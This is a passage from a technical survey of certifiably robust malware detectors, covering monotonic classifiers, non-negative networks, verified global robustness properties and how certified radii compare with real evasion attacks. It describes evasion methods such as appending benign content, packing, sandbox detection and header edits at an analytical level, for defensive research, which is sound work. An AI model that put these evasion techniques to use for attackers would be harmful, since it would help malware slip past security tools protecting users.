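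The number of leaves shouldn't rule this out, because the EMBER2024 detector has 32,000, while the HIGGS model's 300 trees of depth 8 can have up to 76,800 in total. But HIGGS has only 28 features, compared with 2,568 in EMBER2024, and wide limits let the attacker reach many more leaves than a radius of 0.002 does.

A large-spread version would be harder to build. With k = 0.015, different trees' thresholds on the same feature must be more than 0.03 apart, so at most 34 of the 500 trees could use any one feature scaled from 0 to 1. The entries in a byte histogram are mostly far smaller than 0.03, so unless the detector rescaled them, hardly more than one tree could make useful splits on each entry.

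The choice of features can matter more than the choice of model. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* compares detectors that use EMBER features with ones that use hand-picked features. The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 correctly detected malware files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier withstood the attacks on none of the files when it used EMBER features, but on 93.5% when it used the hand-picked ones. A random forest with the hand-picked features withstood them on 98.5% of the files. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, was 94.6%. These are attack results, not certified accuracies, but they suggest that removing easily changed features could make a useful certificate easier to obtain.

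## Detectors that added content cannot fool

Certificates for tree ensembles limit how much each feature can change, but an attacker can add imports, strings or whole sections almost without limit. A monotonic detector accounts for these additions because its malice score never falls when a feature increases.

Suppose such a detector calls a file malicious when its score s reaches a threshold τ, and an attacker raises some features of a detected file x, turning it into x′. Then

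s(x′) ≥ s(x) ≥ τ,

so the detector also calls x′ malicious. Every detected file therefore has an unlimited certified radius for additions. For removals, monotonicity guarantees nothing. The same goes for replacements, which remove one thing and add another.

For example, a detector might use three features, each 0 or 1. Feature A is 1 if the file has an import that is common in malware. Feature B is 1 if the file has a different import that does the same job but is more common in harmless programs. The third feature is 1 if the file has no trusted signature. The monotonic detector adds 3 points for A, 1 for B and 2 for the missing signature, and calls a file malicious at 4 points or more. An ordinary detector uses the same weights, except that it subtracts 3 points for B.

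| Attacker's edit | A | B | No signature | Monotonic score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Add B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Remove A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Replace A with B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Adding B evades only the ordinary detector, while removing or replacing A evades both.

### Monotonic trees on features that are hard to remove

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built such a detector from boosted trees in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). They started with about 200,000 features from VirusTotal, some extracted from the file and others recorded while the program ran in a sandbox. They dropped the kinds of features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the IP addresses a program contacts, and rewrote others so that the easy change always raises the value. About 100,000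 features remained.

| Feature | Equals 1 if | Why an attacker can't easily change it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Import | the program loads a given library | the program probably needs the library |
| File operation | the program performs a given operation on a given path | the malicious work may depend on it |
| Operation count | the program performs an operation at least 2, 4, 8, … times | the malicious work may depend on it |
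| Packer | a tool detects any packer, a program that hides an executable's contents | the unpacked malware may be easier to detect |
| Signature | a given trusted company has not signed the file | the attacker can't obtain the signature |

The packer feature shows why rewriting is necessary. If each packer had its own feature, an attacker could turn one from 1 to 0 by switching packers, but a single feature for all packers would stay at 1.

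Monotonic models can use some evidence that a file is benign, as long as an attacker can't add that evidence. The signature feature is an example, although Microsoft describes these models as using only malicious features.

The tree-building software XGBoost enforces monotonicity during training. When a tree splits on a feature, the branch for higher values must not have a lower score than the other branch. Later splits could still undo this, so XGBoost also sets a bound at the midpoint of the two scores. If the scores are −0.2 and 0.4, every leaf below the first branch must score at most 0.1, and every leaf below the second at least 0.1. Each tree's score, and so the sum over all trees, never falls as the feature increases.

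The dataset contained 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. In the main test, Incer and colleagues trained on scans from before a given date and tested on the next 40,000. On average over five dates, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call this difference of about 13 points the "cost of security". But the ordinary detector also used features that the monotonic one dropped, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of monotonicity from the effect of dropping features.

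In a test that ignored dates, the monotonic detector was about 82% accurate. That is modest, because flagging every program would have scored 78%, the share that were malicious. Accuracy also depends on the data, since Chen and colleagues' monotonic trees did much better on their small PDF collection.

The gap between the two detectors narrowed over time. They were trained on scans from before 22 March 2013 and caught 57.1% and 68.1% of the malware in the scans that followed. On scans from June 2014, the same models caught 44.3% and 46.6%, both with false positive rates of around 4%.

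Incer and colleagues also combined the detectors by flagging a file if either one did. With stricter thresholds for each, the combination caught 72.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.1%, recovering most of the lost detection for ordinary malware. The monotonic part alone caught 55.9%, and no amount of added content can hide those files. An attacker may still be able to hide the other 17%.

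The paper describes the operation counts as thresholds, but its list of the most used features includes names such as "FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4", which look like ranges. If that feature were 1 only for programs that write two to four files, an attacker could turn it off by writing more files. The names may be left over from an earlier design, but the guarantee depends on the features being thresholds, so this needs checking.

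### Non-negative weights in MalConv

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to detectors that work on raw bytes. During training, they reset any negative weight to zero, so a weighted sum of non-negative features cannot fall when a feature rises. The model still learns from benign files how much malicious evidence to require, but nothing in a file can count as evidence that it is benign.

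The simplest detector checks which six-byte sequences, called n-grams, a file contains. Appending data can create new sequences but can't remove existing ones, so the guarantee for appended data is exact. Adding the 41 most benign sequences evaded the ordinary version on every file and the non-negative version on none. The guarantee is not exact for data inserted in the middle of a file, because the insertion can break up to five sequences that span that point.

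Fleshman and colleagues tested the non-negative MalConv by appending a section to 1,000 malicious files and using gradients to choose its bytes. The attack evaded ordinary MalConv on 95.4% of the files and the non-negative version on 0.6%. With a complete guarantee, the second figure would have been zero.

They traced the successful evasions to padding. MalConv pads short files with a special end-of-file marker, which the model had learned to treat as slightly malicious. An appended section replaces some of these markers, and even random bytes in that section were enough to evade detection. However, MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response, and a small file still has plenty of padding after its length doubles, so the lost response may have come from the one window that contained both the program's last bytes and the first markers.

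They propose fixing this by representing the marker as eight zeros. If the numbers for all other bytes are non-negative, appended data can only replace zeros with equal or higher values.

Fleshman and colleagues also expect the defence to work when an attacker inserts bytes between functions, but the argument for appended data doesn't cover insertions. MalConv's 500-byte windows don't overlap, so an insertion shifts later bytes into different windows, as in window voting. A window that gave a strong malicious response may then no longer exist.

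Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021), in *Mal2GCN*, tested an attack that changes the source code instead of the compiled file. They took Lime Crypter, a tool that criminals use to hide malware, added blocks of harmless-looking code that never run, and compiled 2,000 variants with 10% to 500% more lines than the original. Ordinary MalConv detected 7.15% of them, and the non-negative version detected only 0.08%.

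The attacker only added source code, but compiling it replaced bytes throughout the program, and the guarantee doesn't cover replacements. Kargarnovin and colleagues blame the table that turns each byte into eight numbers, since replacing one byte with another can lower some of those numbers even if none is negative. This explains why replacements are a problem, but it doesn't make MalConv vulnerable to appended data. As long as the layers after the filters are monotonic, the score can fall only if an existing window changes or disappears.

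They also cite three other studies that evaded non-negative MalConv, and describe them as appending attacks. One is a black-box attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues (2021), in which the attacker doesn't know the detector's parameters and uses a language model to generate bytes. But another, *Malware Makeover* by Lucas and colleagues (2021), modifies bytes inside the program, so its success doesn't contradict a guarantee about added content.

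The non-negative version has been clearly less accurate on unaltered files in three separate comparisons. Saha and colleagues measured the largest drop, to 88.36%.

| Comparison | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Missed malware, ordinary | Missed malware, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman and colleagues | 94.1% | 89.4% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Kargarnovin and colleagues | 94.98% | 90.50% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
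| Saha and colleagues | 98.61% | 88.36% | – | – |

In Fleshman and colleagues' test, the non-negative version missed four times as much malware as the ordinary one. They consider this acceptable because makers of security products usually prefer missed malware to false alarms, and because the ordinary version fails almost completely under attack.

### Combining evidence without diluting it

Kargarnovin and colleagues' detector, Mal2GCN, represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another. It counts the system calls and text strings that each function uses. A graph neural network with non-negative weights combines these counts into a score. This version was 96.41% accurate, one percentage point below the version with unrestricted weights, and detected all 2,000 variants of Lime Crypter.

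Mal2GCN's guarantee covers only system calls and strings added inside existing functions, which is how the tested attack worked, and not new functions or new calls between functions. Mal2GCN averages its results over all functions, and the proof treats the number of functions as fixed. If two functions have values of 4 and 2, the average is 3, but adding two functions with a value of 0 lowers it to 1.5. The network also gives each connection less weight when a function has more of them, so extra calls between functions can have a similar effect.

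Keeping the maximum instead of the average avoids this problem. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, use the maximum in MalSets, a detector for Android apps. It receives an app as a set of text strings that describe its permissions, system calls and other properties. MalSets works in three steps:

1. Convert each string separately into 200 numbers.
2. For each of the 200 positions, keep the highest number from any string.
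3. Add up the 200 results with non-negative weights.

An added string can raise one of the 200 maxima but can't lower any, so only the last step needs a constraint, and the network that converts the strings can use negative weights. But constraining only the last layer doesn't work in a network that adds the features together first, because benign features can cancel malicious ones before they reach that layer. Fleshman and colleagues had suggested that a non-negative last layer with non-negative inputs would be enough, although in practice they constrained every layer. When Herzog and colleagues tried the last-layer constraint on an older Android network, their strongest attack evaded it on every detected file.

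They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates from 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Without monotonicity | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |

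Herzog and colleagues attacked each detector by adding up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. None of the attacks evaded a monotonic detector, but the strongest one evaded the non-monotonic version of MalSets on 96.5% of detected malware. The constraint still lowers MalSets' F1 score by about a fifth, but the monotonic version slightly outperforms the ordinary boosted trees.

Some of the accuracy lost to monotonicity is unavoidable with a given set of features. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotonic detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues found this overlap for 32% of the malware with the 10,000 features that most of the other detectors use. When they used all the strings as features, the overlap fell to 3%. Richer features can therefore reduce this loss, provided an attacker still can't remove them.

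### A monotonic form for every robust detector

Pierre-François Gimenez, Sarath Sivaprasad and Mario Fritz put these designs into a general framework in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They start from a list M of transformations available to the attacker and write P ≤ P′ if those transformations can turn program P into P′. A detector is robust if, whenever P ≤ P′ and it classifies P as malicious, it also classifies P′ as malicious.

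Their certified design combines a feature extractor whose values never fall under the transformations in M with a monotonic classifier. If P ≤ P′, the extractor gives P′ feature values at least as high as those of P, so the classifier gives P′ a score at least as high. This holds for changes of any size, including those that don't add content, as long as no feature value falls.

They also prove a kind of converse. Let φ be the feature extractor and f a robust classifier. Then there are functions g and h such that

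f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P)))),

where g processes the extracted features further and the combination of h and f is monotonic. According to the theorem, every robust detector can therefore be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitable features.

The proof ranks all feature lists by the score that the original detector, f, gives them. The function g turns this ranking into new numbers, and h turns each number back into a feature list with the same score. In the simplest case, g calculates f's score as the only new feature, and a classifier that returns this feature unchanged is monotonic. So the theorem shows that a monotonic form exists, but it doesn't help find a robust detector, because g may already contain the whole detector.

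One step in the proof also needs correcting, because it assumes that an attack on a robust detector can never lower the score. The definition requires only that the verdict doesn't change, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 can still be robust if an attack lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.8. Ranking files by verdict instead of score fixes the step, since an attack on a robust detector can't turn a malicious verdict into a benign one.

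### Learning the features from attacks

ERDALT, short for "Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation", tries to learn g from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one. The count for the first call falls by 1 and the count for the second rises by 1, so the first count is not a safe feature. But the sum of the two counts doesn't change, so a monotonic classifier can use it. In the earlier three-feature example, a single feature for "A or B" would likewise have prevented the replacement from evading detection.

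ERDALT passes linear combinations of the features, formed by a linear layer L, to a monotonic neural network. For each known attack, it calculates the change δ that the attack makes to the features. Training penalises L whenever any component of L(δ) is negative. Several edits in a row change the features by δ₁ + δ₂ + …, and because L is linear, they change its output by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + …. If every component of these terms is non-negative, the inputs to the monotonic network cannot decrease, so the score cannot decrease either.

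ERDALT provides a certificate only if the number of possible changes δ is finite, training includes all of them, and the finished layer satisfies the constraint for every one. Gimenez and colleagues had 1,033 adversarial examples in their experiments, so they describe ERDALT as empirically robust and not certified.

The features in those experiments probably don't meet the first condition either. ERDALT assumes that a transformation changes the features by the same amount in every file. EMBER's byte histogram breaks this assumption, because appending 1,000 zeros changes a small file's proportions much more than a large one's.

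The certified design uses 40 hand-picked features, including the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs that someone has removed a signature. The table gives further results from Gimenez and colleagues' comparison of these features with EMBER's. The third column shows the share of detected malware that was still detected under every attack.

| Features and model | AUC | Survived attacks | Proof against additions |
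|---|---|---|---|
| 40 features, monotonic network | 69.0% | 100% | Yes, if the features can't fall |
| 40 features, monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | Yes, if the features can't fall |
| 40 features, ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | No |
| 40 features, ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | No |
| EMBER, monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | No |
| EMBER, ordinary boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | No |
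| EMBER, ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% | No |
| EMBER, ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% | No |

With the 40 features, the monotonic constraint lowers the AUC by 21 points for the neural network and 16 for the boosted trees. The ordinary network withstood the same attacks without the constraint, so the experiment shows no practical benefit from the proof, and any benefit would be against attacks that were not tested.

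ERDALT loses much less accuracy, but a simpler method did better in the same tests. Gimenez and colleagues kept only the EMBER features whose values never fell in the 1,033 examples and trained an ordinary random forest on them. The forest had an AUC of 95.2% and withstood every attack tested. That result is also only empirical, because a new attack could lower one of those features.

### Making sure that attacks can only add

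Attacks evaded the monotonic trees on EMBER features for more than a quarter of the files because the feature extractor didn't meet the condition. Adding strings to a program lowers the proportions of the bytes that the strings don't contain, so those features change as if content had been removed. A histogram of counts would avoid this for appended data, because appending can't lower a count. But counts grow with file size, so a monotonic detector might flag large harmless programs.

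Packing breaks the condition in another way. Incer and colleagues treat using a packer as an addition, and it raises their packer feature. But a packed file can hide the libraries that the original program listed, which lowers the import features. Their sandbox may recover these features when the program runs and loads the libraries.

A similar problem arises when malware detects that it is running in a sandbox and behaves harmlessly. The attacker has only added a check, but the sandbox no longer records the malicious file operations, processes and registry changes. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies monotonicity to logs of running programs, so new lines cannot lower the score. This protects against harmless activity added to the log, but not against malware that avoids the actions that would incriminate it.

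A guarantee for real files requires checking the feature extractor as carefully as the classifier. Comparing features before and after known attacks can reveal which features decrease in value, but showing that a feature never decreases requires analyzing the file format, the extraction software and every transformation in the threat model.

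## Classifiers with properties verified for every input

Monotonicity is one of several properties that a classifier can have for every input. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Yizheng Chen, Shiqi Wang and colleagues (2021) define five of these properties and train classifiers that provably have them. They tested the method on websites and Twitter spam, not on Windows executables or PDFs.

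### From one file to all files

Robustness certificates for 1,000 test files cover only the neighbourhoods of those files, and next month's malware will usually lie outside all of them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) also point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that local robustness does not generalise to unseen inputs.

A global property instead covers every possible input x together with its altered versions x′. The developer proves it once, before deployment. When malware changes, the detector may well catch less of it, but the proven limits on how an edit can change its score still hold.

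No useful classifier can satisfy the most obvious global property, that changing a single feature never alters the verdict. A malicious input can be turned into a benign one by changing one feature at a time, and the verdict has to flip at some step. A workable property must therefore allow some verdicts to change.

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) give the network an extra output class for inputs whose verdict is not locally robust. They use a global Lipschitz bound, a constant that limits how fast the network's outputs can change anywhere in the input space. Chen and colleagues instead restrict which features may change, the direction of the change, or which verdicts must stay the same.

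### Five properties and what they cost an attacker

Let F(x) be the classifier's score for input x. The classifier labels x malicious when F(x) ≥ 0. The function g(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns the score into a confidence between 0 and 1, so a score of zero gives a confidence of 0.5. Each property holds for all pairs of inputs x and x′ that meet its condition.

| Property | Condition on x and x′ | Guarantee |
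|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | They differ only in feature j, and xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ | F(x) ≤ F(x′) |
| Stability | They differ only in feature j | The scores differ by at most c |
| High confidence | They differ only in feature j, and g(F(x)) ≥ δ | g(F(x′)) ≥ 0.5 |
| Redundancy | They differ only within one group of features, and g(F(x)) ≥ δ | g(F(x′)) ≥ 0.5 |
| Small neighbourhood | No feature differs by more than ε standard deviations | The scores differ by at most c × ε |

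Monotonicity suits features that are cheap to change in one direction and expensive in the other. A spammer can open a new Twitter account for almost nothing but has to wait years, or pay, for an old one. If the score can only fall as an account gets older, the spammer can use age to lower it only by taking the expensive route. (The table shows the increasing form, and the decreasing form reverses the last inequality.)

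An attacker can easily raise or lower some features, such as the length of a profile description. Monotonicity doesn't help with these, because the attacker can move the feature in whichever direction lowers the score. Stability ensures that changing one such feature moves the score by at most c, so changing three stable features moves it by at most 3c.

Stability can be too strict for a feature that is easy to change but also informative. The high-confidence property lets the feature have more influence, as long as changing it alone can't turn a high-confidence malicious classification into a benign one. With a confidence threshold of δ = 0.98, this applies to samples that score at least log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. The property still holds if changing the feature lowers a score of 3.9 to zero.

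Attackers can often alter several features with one kind of change. A spammer who rewrites an account's tweets can alter the share with links, the share that mention other users and how similar the tweets are to one another. The redundancy property puts such features in one group and requires that no changes within that group can overturn a confident verdict. To evade a confident verdict, the attacker then has to alter features in at least two groups, which requires a second kind of change.

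The small-neighbourhood property covers an attacker who changes every feature slightly, for example by posting a few more tweets and following a few more accounts. Unlike a plain distance between feature lists, it puts the features on a common scale by dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation in the training data. But how much a feature varies among the training samples may have little to do with how hard it is for an attacker to change.

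### Rules that a solver can check

Chen and colleagues build their classifier from logic rules. Each rule has one or more conditions that compare a feature with a threshold, and a weight that the classifier adds to the score when all the conditions hold. Any tree ensemble can take this form, with one rule for each leaf.

This structure lets a solver check infinitely many inputs. If the rules compare account age only with 90 and 365 days, all ages between those thresholds have the same effect on the score. The solver can therefore use true-or-false variables for the threshold comparisons, as in the search for the smallest evasion of a tree ensemble. But the original sample is now unknown too, so the solver needs two copies of these variables, one for x and one for x′. The copies must agree on every feature that the attacker can't change, and the solver searches for a pair that breaks the property.

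The rules also make violations easy to correct. Once the solver finds a violating pair, x and x′, the rules that apply to each are known, so the difference between their scores is a sum of rule weights. Limiting that difference gives a linear constraint on the weights, which also covers every other pair that triggers the same rules.

### Training with counterexamples

The training method has two parts, a booster and a fixer. The booster adds rules so that the classifier can fit the data better, and the fixer restores the properties that the new rules have broken. They work as follows:

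1. The booster adds rules and fits them to the training data.
2. The solver searches all inputs for a counterexample, a pair that breaks one of the required properties.
3. If it finds one, the fixer turns the pair into a constraint on the classifier.
4. The fixer refits the classifier under all the constraints collected so far, and the solver searches again.
5. When the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the booster can add more rules.

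Steps 2 to 4 follow a method from automatic programming called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which one program proposes a solution and another looks for an input on which the solution fails. Adversarial training also alternates between finding attacks and retraining, but it stops after a set amount of training, whether or not attacks remain. Here, training ends with a proof, and the counterexamples can lie anywhere in the input space, including regions with no training samples.

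If the thresholds stay fixed during the repairs, the loop has to end, because a pair can trigger only finitely many combinations of rules and each constraint deals with one of them. A solution always exists, since setting every weight to zero satisfies all five properties. The practical questions are how long the solver takes and how accurate the classifier remains.

### One round with two rules

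Suppose a spam classifier starts from a score of −1 and has two rules:

- If more than 40% of an account's tweets contain links, add a.
- If the account is less than 90 days old, add b.

Fitting the data gives a = 4 and b = 0.5. The developer wants the high-confidence property with δ = 0.95 for the share of tweets with links, which is easy to change. This δ corresponds to a score of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.944.

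The solver finds a 30-day-old account with links in 60% of its tweets. Its score is −1 + 4 + 0.5 = 3.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 97%. If the spammer reduces the links to 10%, the score falls to −0.5 and the verdict becomes benign, so the original and modified accounts form a counterexample.

A simple way to rule it out is to limit the drop in score to 2.944, so that no score of 2.944 or more can fall below zero. The drop in this pair equals a, so the constraint is a ≤ 2.944. Suppose refitting then gives a = 2.94 and raises b to 1.5, because more of the evidence now has to come from account age.

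| Account | Score before | Score after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, many links | 3.5 | 3.44 | 97% |
| Old, many links | 3.0 | 1.94 | 87% |
| New, few links | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Old, few links | −1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |

The solver searches again and finds no counterexample, because changing only the links can now lower the score by at most 2.94, whatever the account's age. The round then ends.

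A new spam account with many links can no longer evade detection by cutting its links, because its score stays at 0.5. An old spam account still can, because its score drops from 1.94 to −1. The property allows this drop because the classifier was only 87% confident. The repair has also created false positives, because the classifier now flags every new account with few links, including those of ordinary users.

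The classifier could also meet the property without becoming harder to evade. Dividing the starting score and both original weights by 10 leaves every verdict the same but lowers the highest score to 0.35 and the highest confidence to about 59%. No account then reaches 95%, so the property holds without protecting any of them. This scaling also shrinks every change in score by a factor of 10, which makes stability and the small-neighbourhood property easier to satisfy. Ordinary training discourages this scaling because its loss penalises low confidence in correct verdicts, but the properties don't prevent it. A high-confidence or redundancy guarantee is therefore informative only when reported with the share of malicious samples that reach δ.

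### Results on websites and Twitter spam

Chen and colleagues tested the method on detecting Twitter accounts that send spam, links in tweets that lead to spam, and cryptojacking, in which a website uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency without their consent. On all three datasets, they trained classifiers with different global properties, and with several properties at once. They describe the resulting loss in performance as modest.

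Their main example is a classifier for spam accounts that has five properties at once. Compared with an ordinary XGBoost model, which has none of the properties, its true positive rate (the share of spam accounts it catches) was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher. If these figures are percentage points, the verified classifier would miss about 540 more of every 10,000 spam accounts and flag about 10 more of every 10,000 legitimate ones.

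Nearly all of the added errors are missed spam. In the earlier PDF work by some of the same researchers, the added errors were mainly false alarms, probably because that classifier had to flag every allowed variant of the malware. Most of the global properties only limit how far a score can move or protect high-confidence verdicts. A classifier can satisfy these properties by lowering its confidence that samples are malicious, which makes it miss more spam.

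### Later work on malware

No later study, up to October 2026, seems to prove stability, high confidence, redundancy or the small-neighbourhood property for a learned malware detector. The closest work on malware has other aims. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives a guarantee for all files, but it relies on monotonicity. *Case Study* (2024) applies formal verification to neural networks that identify malware or sort it into families, and still describes this as novel.

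*Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) proves six properties of the software around a detector. The researchers' model, based on a production system from the security company Bitdefender, describes how a computer reaches a verdict when detection servers fail and it has to fall back on older servers or a local engine. They used SPIN, a program that checks every possible run of a model, to show that the fallback logic never causes a false positive and that missed malware can result only from the weakest fallback mode. The proofs take the behaviour of the detection engines as given, so they complement a proof about the classifier but can't replace one.

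### How far general verifiers reach

Tools for checking global properties have improved considerably outside malware detection. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) study feature sensitivity in tree ensembles. An ensemble is sensitive to chosen features if two inputs exist that differ only in those features but receive clearly different outputs. If no such pair exists, the ensemble has a global property similar to stability or redundancy.

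Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, prove that this problem is NP-hard even when every tree has a depth of 1. Their method still handles ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, which can have 204,800 leaves, more than six times as many as the EMBER2024 detector. They also found that existing tools often return examples far from the training data, so they added an option to search only for realistic pairs. This restricted search gives more useful examples of weaknesses, but even if it finds none, the ensemble may still have weaknesses on unusual inputs, which an attacker may be able to create.

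*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures how widespread sensitivity is, which a single sensitive pair can't show. It counts the regions of the input space where a change to the chosen features can move the score by more than a set amount. Its tool, XCount, estimates this number to within 10% with 90% confidence. The tests covered 3,194 problems from ten datasets, including web spam but no malware, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem, XCount solved 1,552, compared with 721 for the next best tool. It solved fewer than half of the problems that had more than 400 distinct thresholds, even though the altered input could cross only one threshold in total.

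Naik and colleagues also used the counts to study regularisation, a penalty that discourages complex trees during training. On census data, a stronger penalty reduced the number of sensitive regions while accuracy hardly changed. Regularisation might therefore leave a solver with fewer violations to repair, though it doesn't prove that a property holds.

Neural networks are harder to check globally because the check has to follow two inputs through the network at once, and each can be anywhere. Bounding each output separately loses the fact that the inputs are close together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The standard bounds it uses put each output between 0 and 3, so subtracting the bounds for two runs allows a difference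 of 3. But if each input changes by at most 0.01, the output can change by at most 0.02. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, gets much closer to the real difference by bounding it directly, layer by layer, alongside the two runs.

They check two versions of confidence-based robustness. In the asymmetric version, no small change may alter a verdict whose confidence is above τ. The symmetric version rules out such a change only if the new verdict's confidence is also above τ. The table shows some of their results, with a time limit of two hours.

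| Network | Hidden units | Inputs | Change per input | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.5 s | Proved in 2.0 s |
| Particle type | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.8 | No answer | Proved in 58 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved in 6,742 s | Proved in 6,355 s |
| Human activity | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 s | Proved in 11 s |
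| Human activity | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.9 | No answer | Proved in 11 s |
| Human activity | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 s |

The previous tool for this property handled networks of up to 15 hidden units. Size alone doesn't determine the difficulty, since TwoSafe needs only 1.4 seconds for the largest network but gets no answer for one with 80 units. The researchers who trained the largest network used a form of regularisation known to make verification easier. The aircraft result also covers only part of the input space.

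For malware, the symmetric version would be too weak in most settings. An attacker needs only a benign verdict, and even a low-confidence one is enough unless the operator holds uncertain files for inspection.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the lowest confidence above which a network's verdict never changes under a given kind of edit. Their tool computes lower and upper bounds on this value. After three hours, the gap between them averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an existing verifier. With such a result, the operator of a malware detector could identify which verdicts are protected without choosing δ in advance.

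Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate robustness statistically over meaningful inputs only, which they describe with a program that generates them at random. This avoids penalising a classifier for its behaviour on feature lists that no real file could have. However, the result allows for rare failures, which attackers look for.

### What executables and PDFs would require

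To use Chen and colleagues' method on Windows malware, a developer would first have to work out which features change together and how hard each change is for a malware author. For example, a stability property for one entry of the byte histogram is of little use when appending data can shift all 256 entries at once. The redundancy property fits better if the developer puts everything that appended data can change in one group. The detector would then need enough evidence outside that group to keep every confident verdict, however the group's features change.

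The solver would also have to handle much larger models. The EMBER2024 detector's trees have 31,500 splits in total. Many may share a threshold, but the number of distinct thresholds is probably still far above 400, the point beyond which XCount solves fewer than half of its problems. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is easier than counting sensitive regions, and Varshney and colleagues' results suggest that a single check might be feasible. But training needs a new check after every repair, so a smaller model with fewer features would be a more realistic start.

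PDFs look more promising because Hidost's path features already fall into separate groups, one for each of the 42 subtrees under the root. With redundancy across these groups, no change within a single subtree could reverse a confident malicious verdict. This guarantee would hold for every PDF, including future malware, and would cover insertions and deletions made together, which the separate certificates for PDFs don't cover. However, the classifier would need strong evidence from at least two subtrees, which may be difficult to find in malicious PDFs that have only four or five subtrees.

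The neural-network results don't transfer as easily. The PDF classifier has 400 hidden units, fewer than the largest network that TwoSafe verified, but it has 3,514 inputs, compared with that network's 561. More importantly, TwoSafe's proofs for that network cover changes of at most 0.01 per input. Each path feature is either 0 or 1, so such a proof wouldn't cover any edit that changes a feature.

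## Certified sizes compared with what attackers change

RS-Del's median certified radius on Windows malware is 137 bytes with good accuracy, or 688 bytes with much lower accuracy. DRSM-8 can withstand one overwritten block of about 255 KB, but only on 41% of files. How useful these guarantees are in practice depends on how many bytes attackers change and where.

### How much published attacks change

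Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on Windows malware and measured the Levenshtein distance between the original and altered files. The table compares the median distance over 500 files from Sleipnir2 with the two RS-Del radii.

| Attack | What it changes | Median distance | Compared with 137 bytes | Compared with 688 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | Section names, checksum, debug information and similar fields | 17 bytes | Inside | Inside |
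| DOS header | Bytes that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | Inside | Inside |
| Displaced code (Disp) | Code moved to a new section, with filler left in its place | 17.2 KB | 126 times as large | 25 times as large |
| Slack space | Unused space between sections and after the last one | 34.7 KB | 253 times as large | 50 times as large |
| GAMMA | Whole sections added from benign programs | 2.10 MB | About 15,000 times as large | About 3,000 times as large |

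The DOS header is 64 bytes long and Windows needs six of them, so an attack on that header can change at most 58 bytes. RS-Del's certificate covers such an attack on most files. However, even against MalConv without smoothing, the DOS header attack never evaded detection in these tests, and the attack on header fields did so on at most 1% of files.

Both attacks worked only by querying the detector. Saha and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the model's parameters and writes noise into the same part of the DOS header. A 137-byte certificate holds against that attacker too, because it covers any bytes the attacker could write there.

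The other three attacks are far outside the radius. Gibert and colleagues criticise RS-Del for this, noting that current attacks usually change thousands of bytes. Huang and colleagues, who developed RS-Del, describe certification against changes of thousands or millions of bytes as an open problem. They calculate that a 128-byte certificate for a 10 KB file covers more than 10^606 files, but these don't include a typical variant with displaced code.

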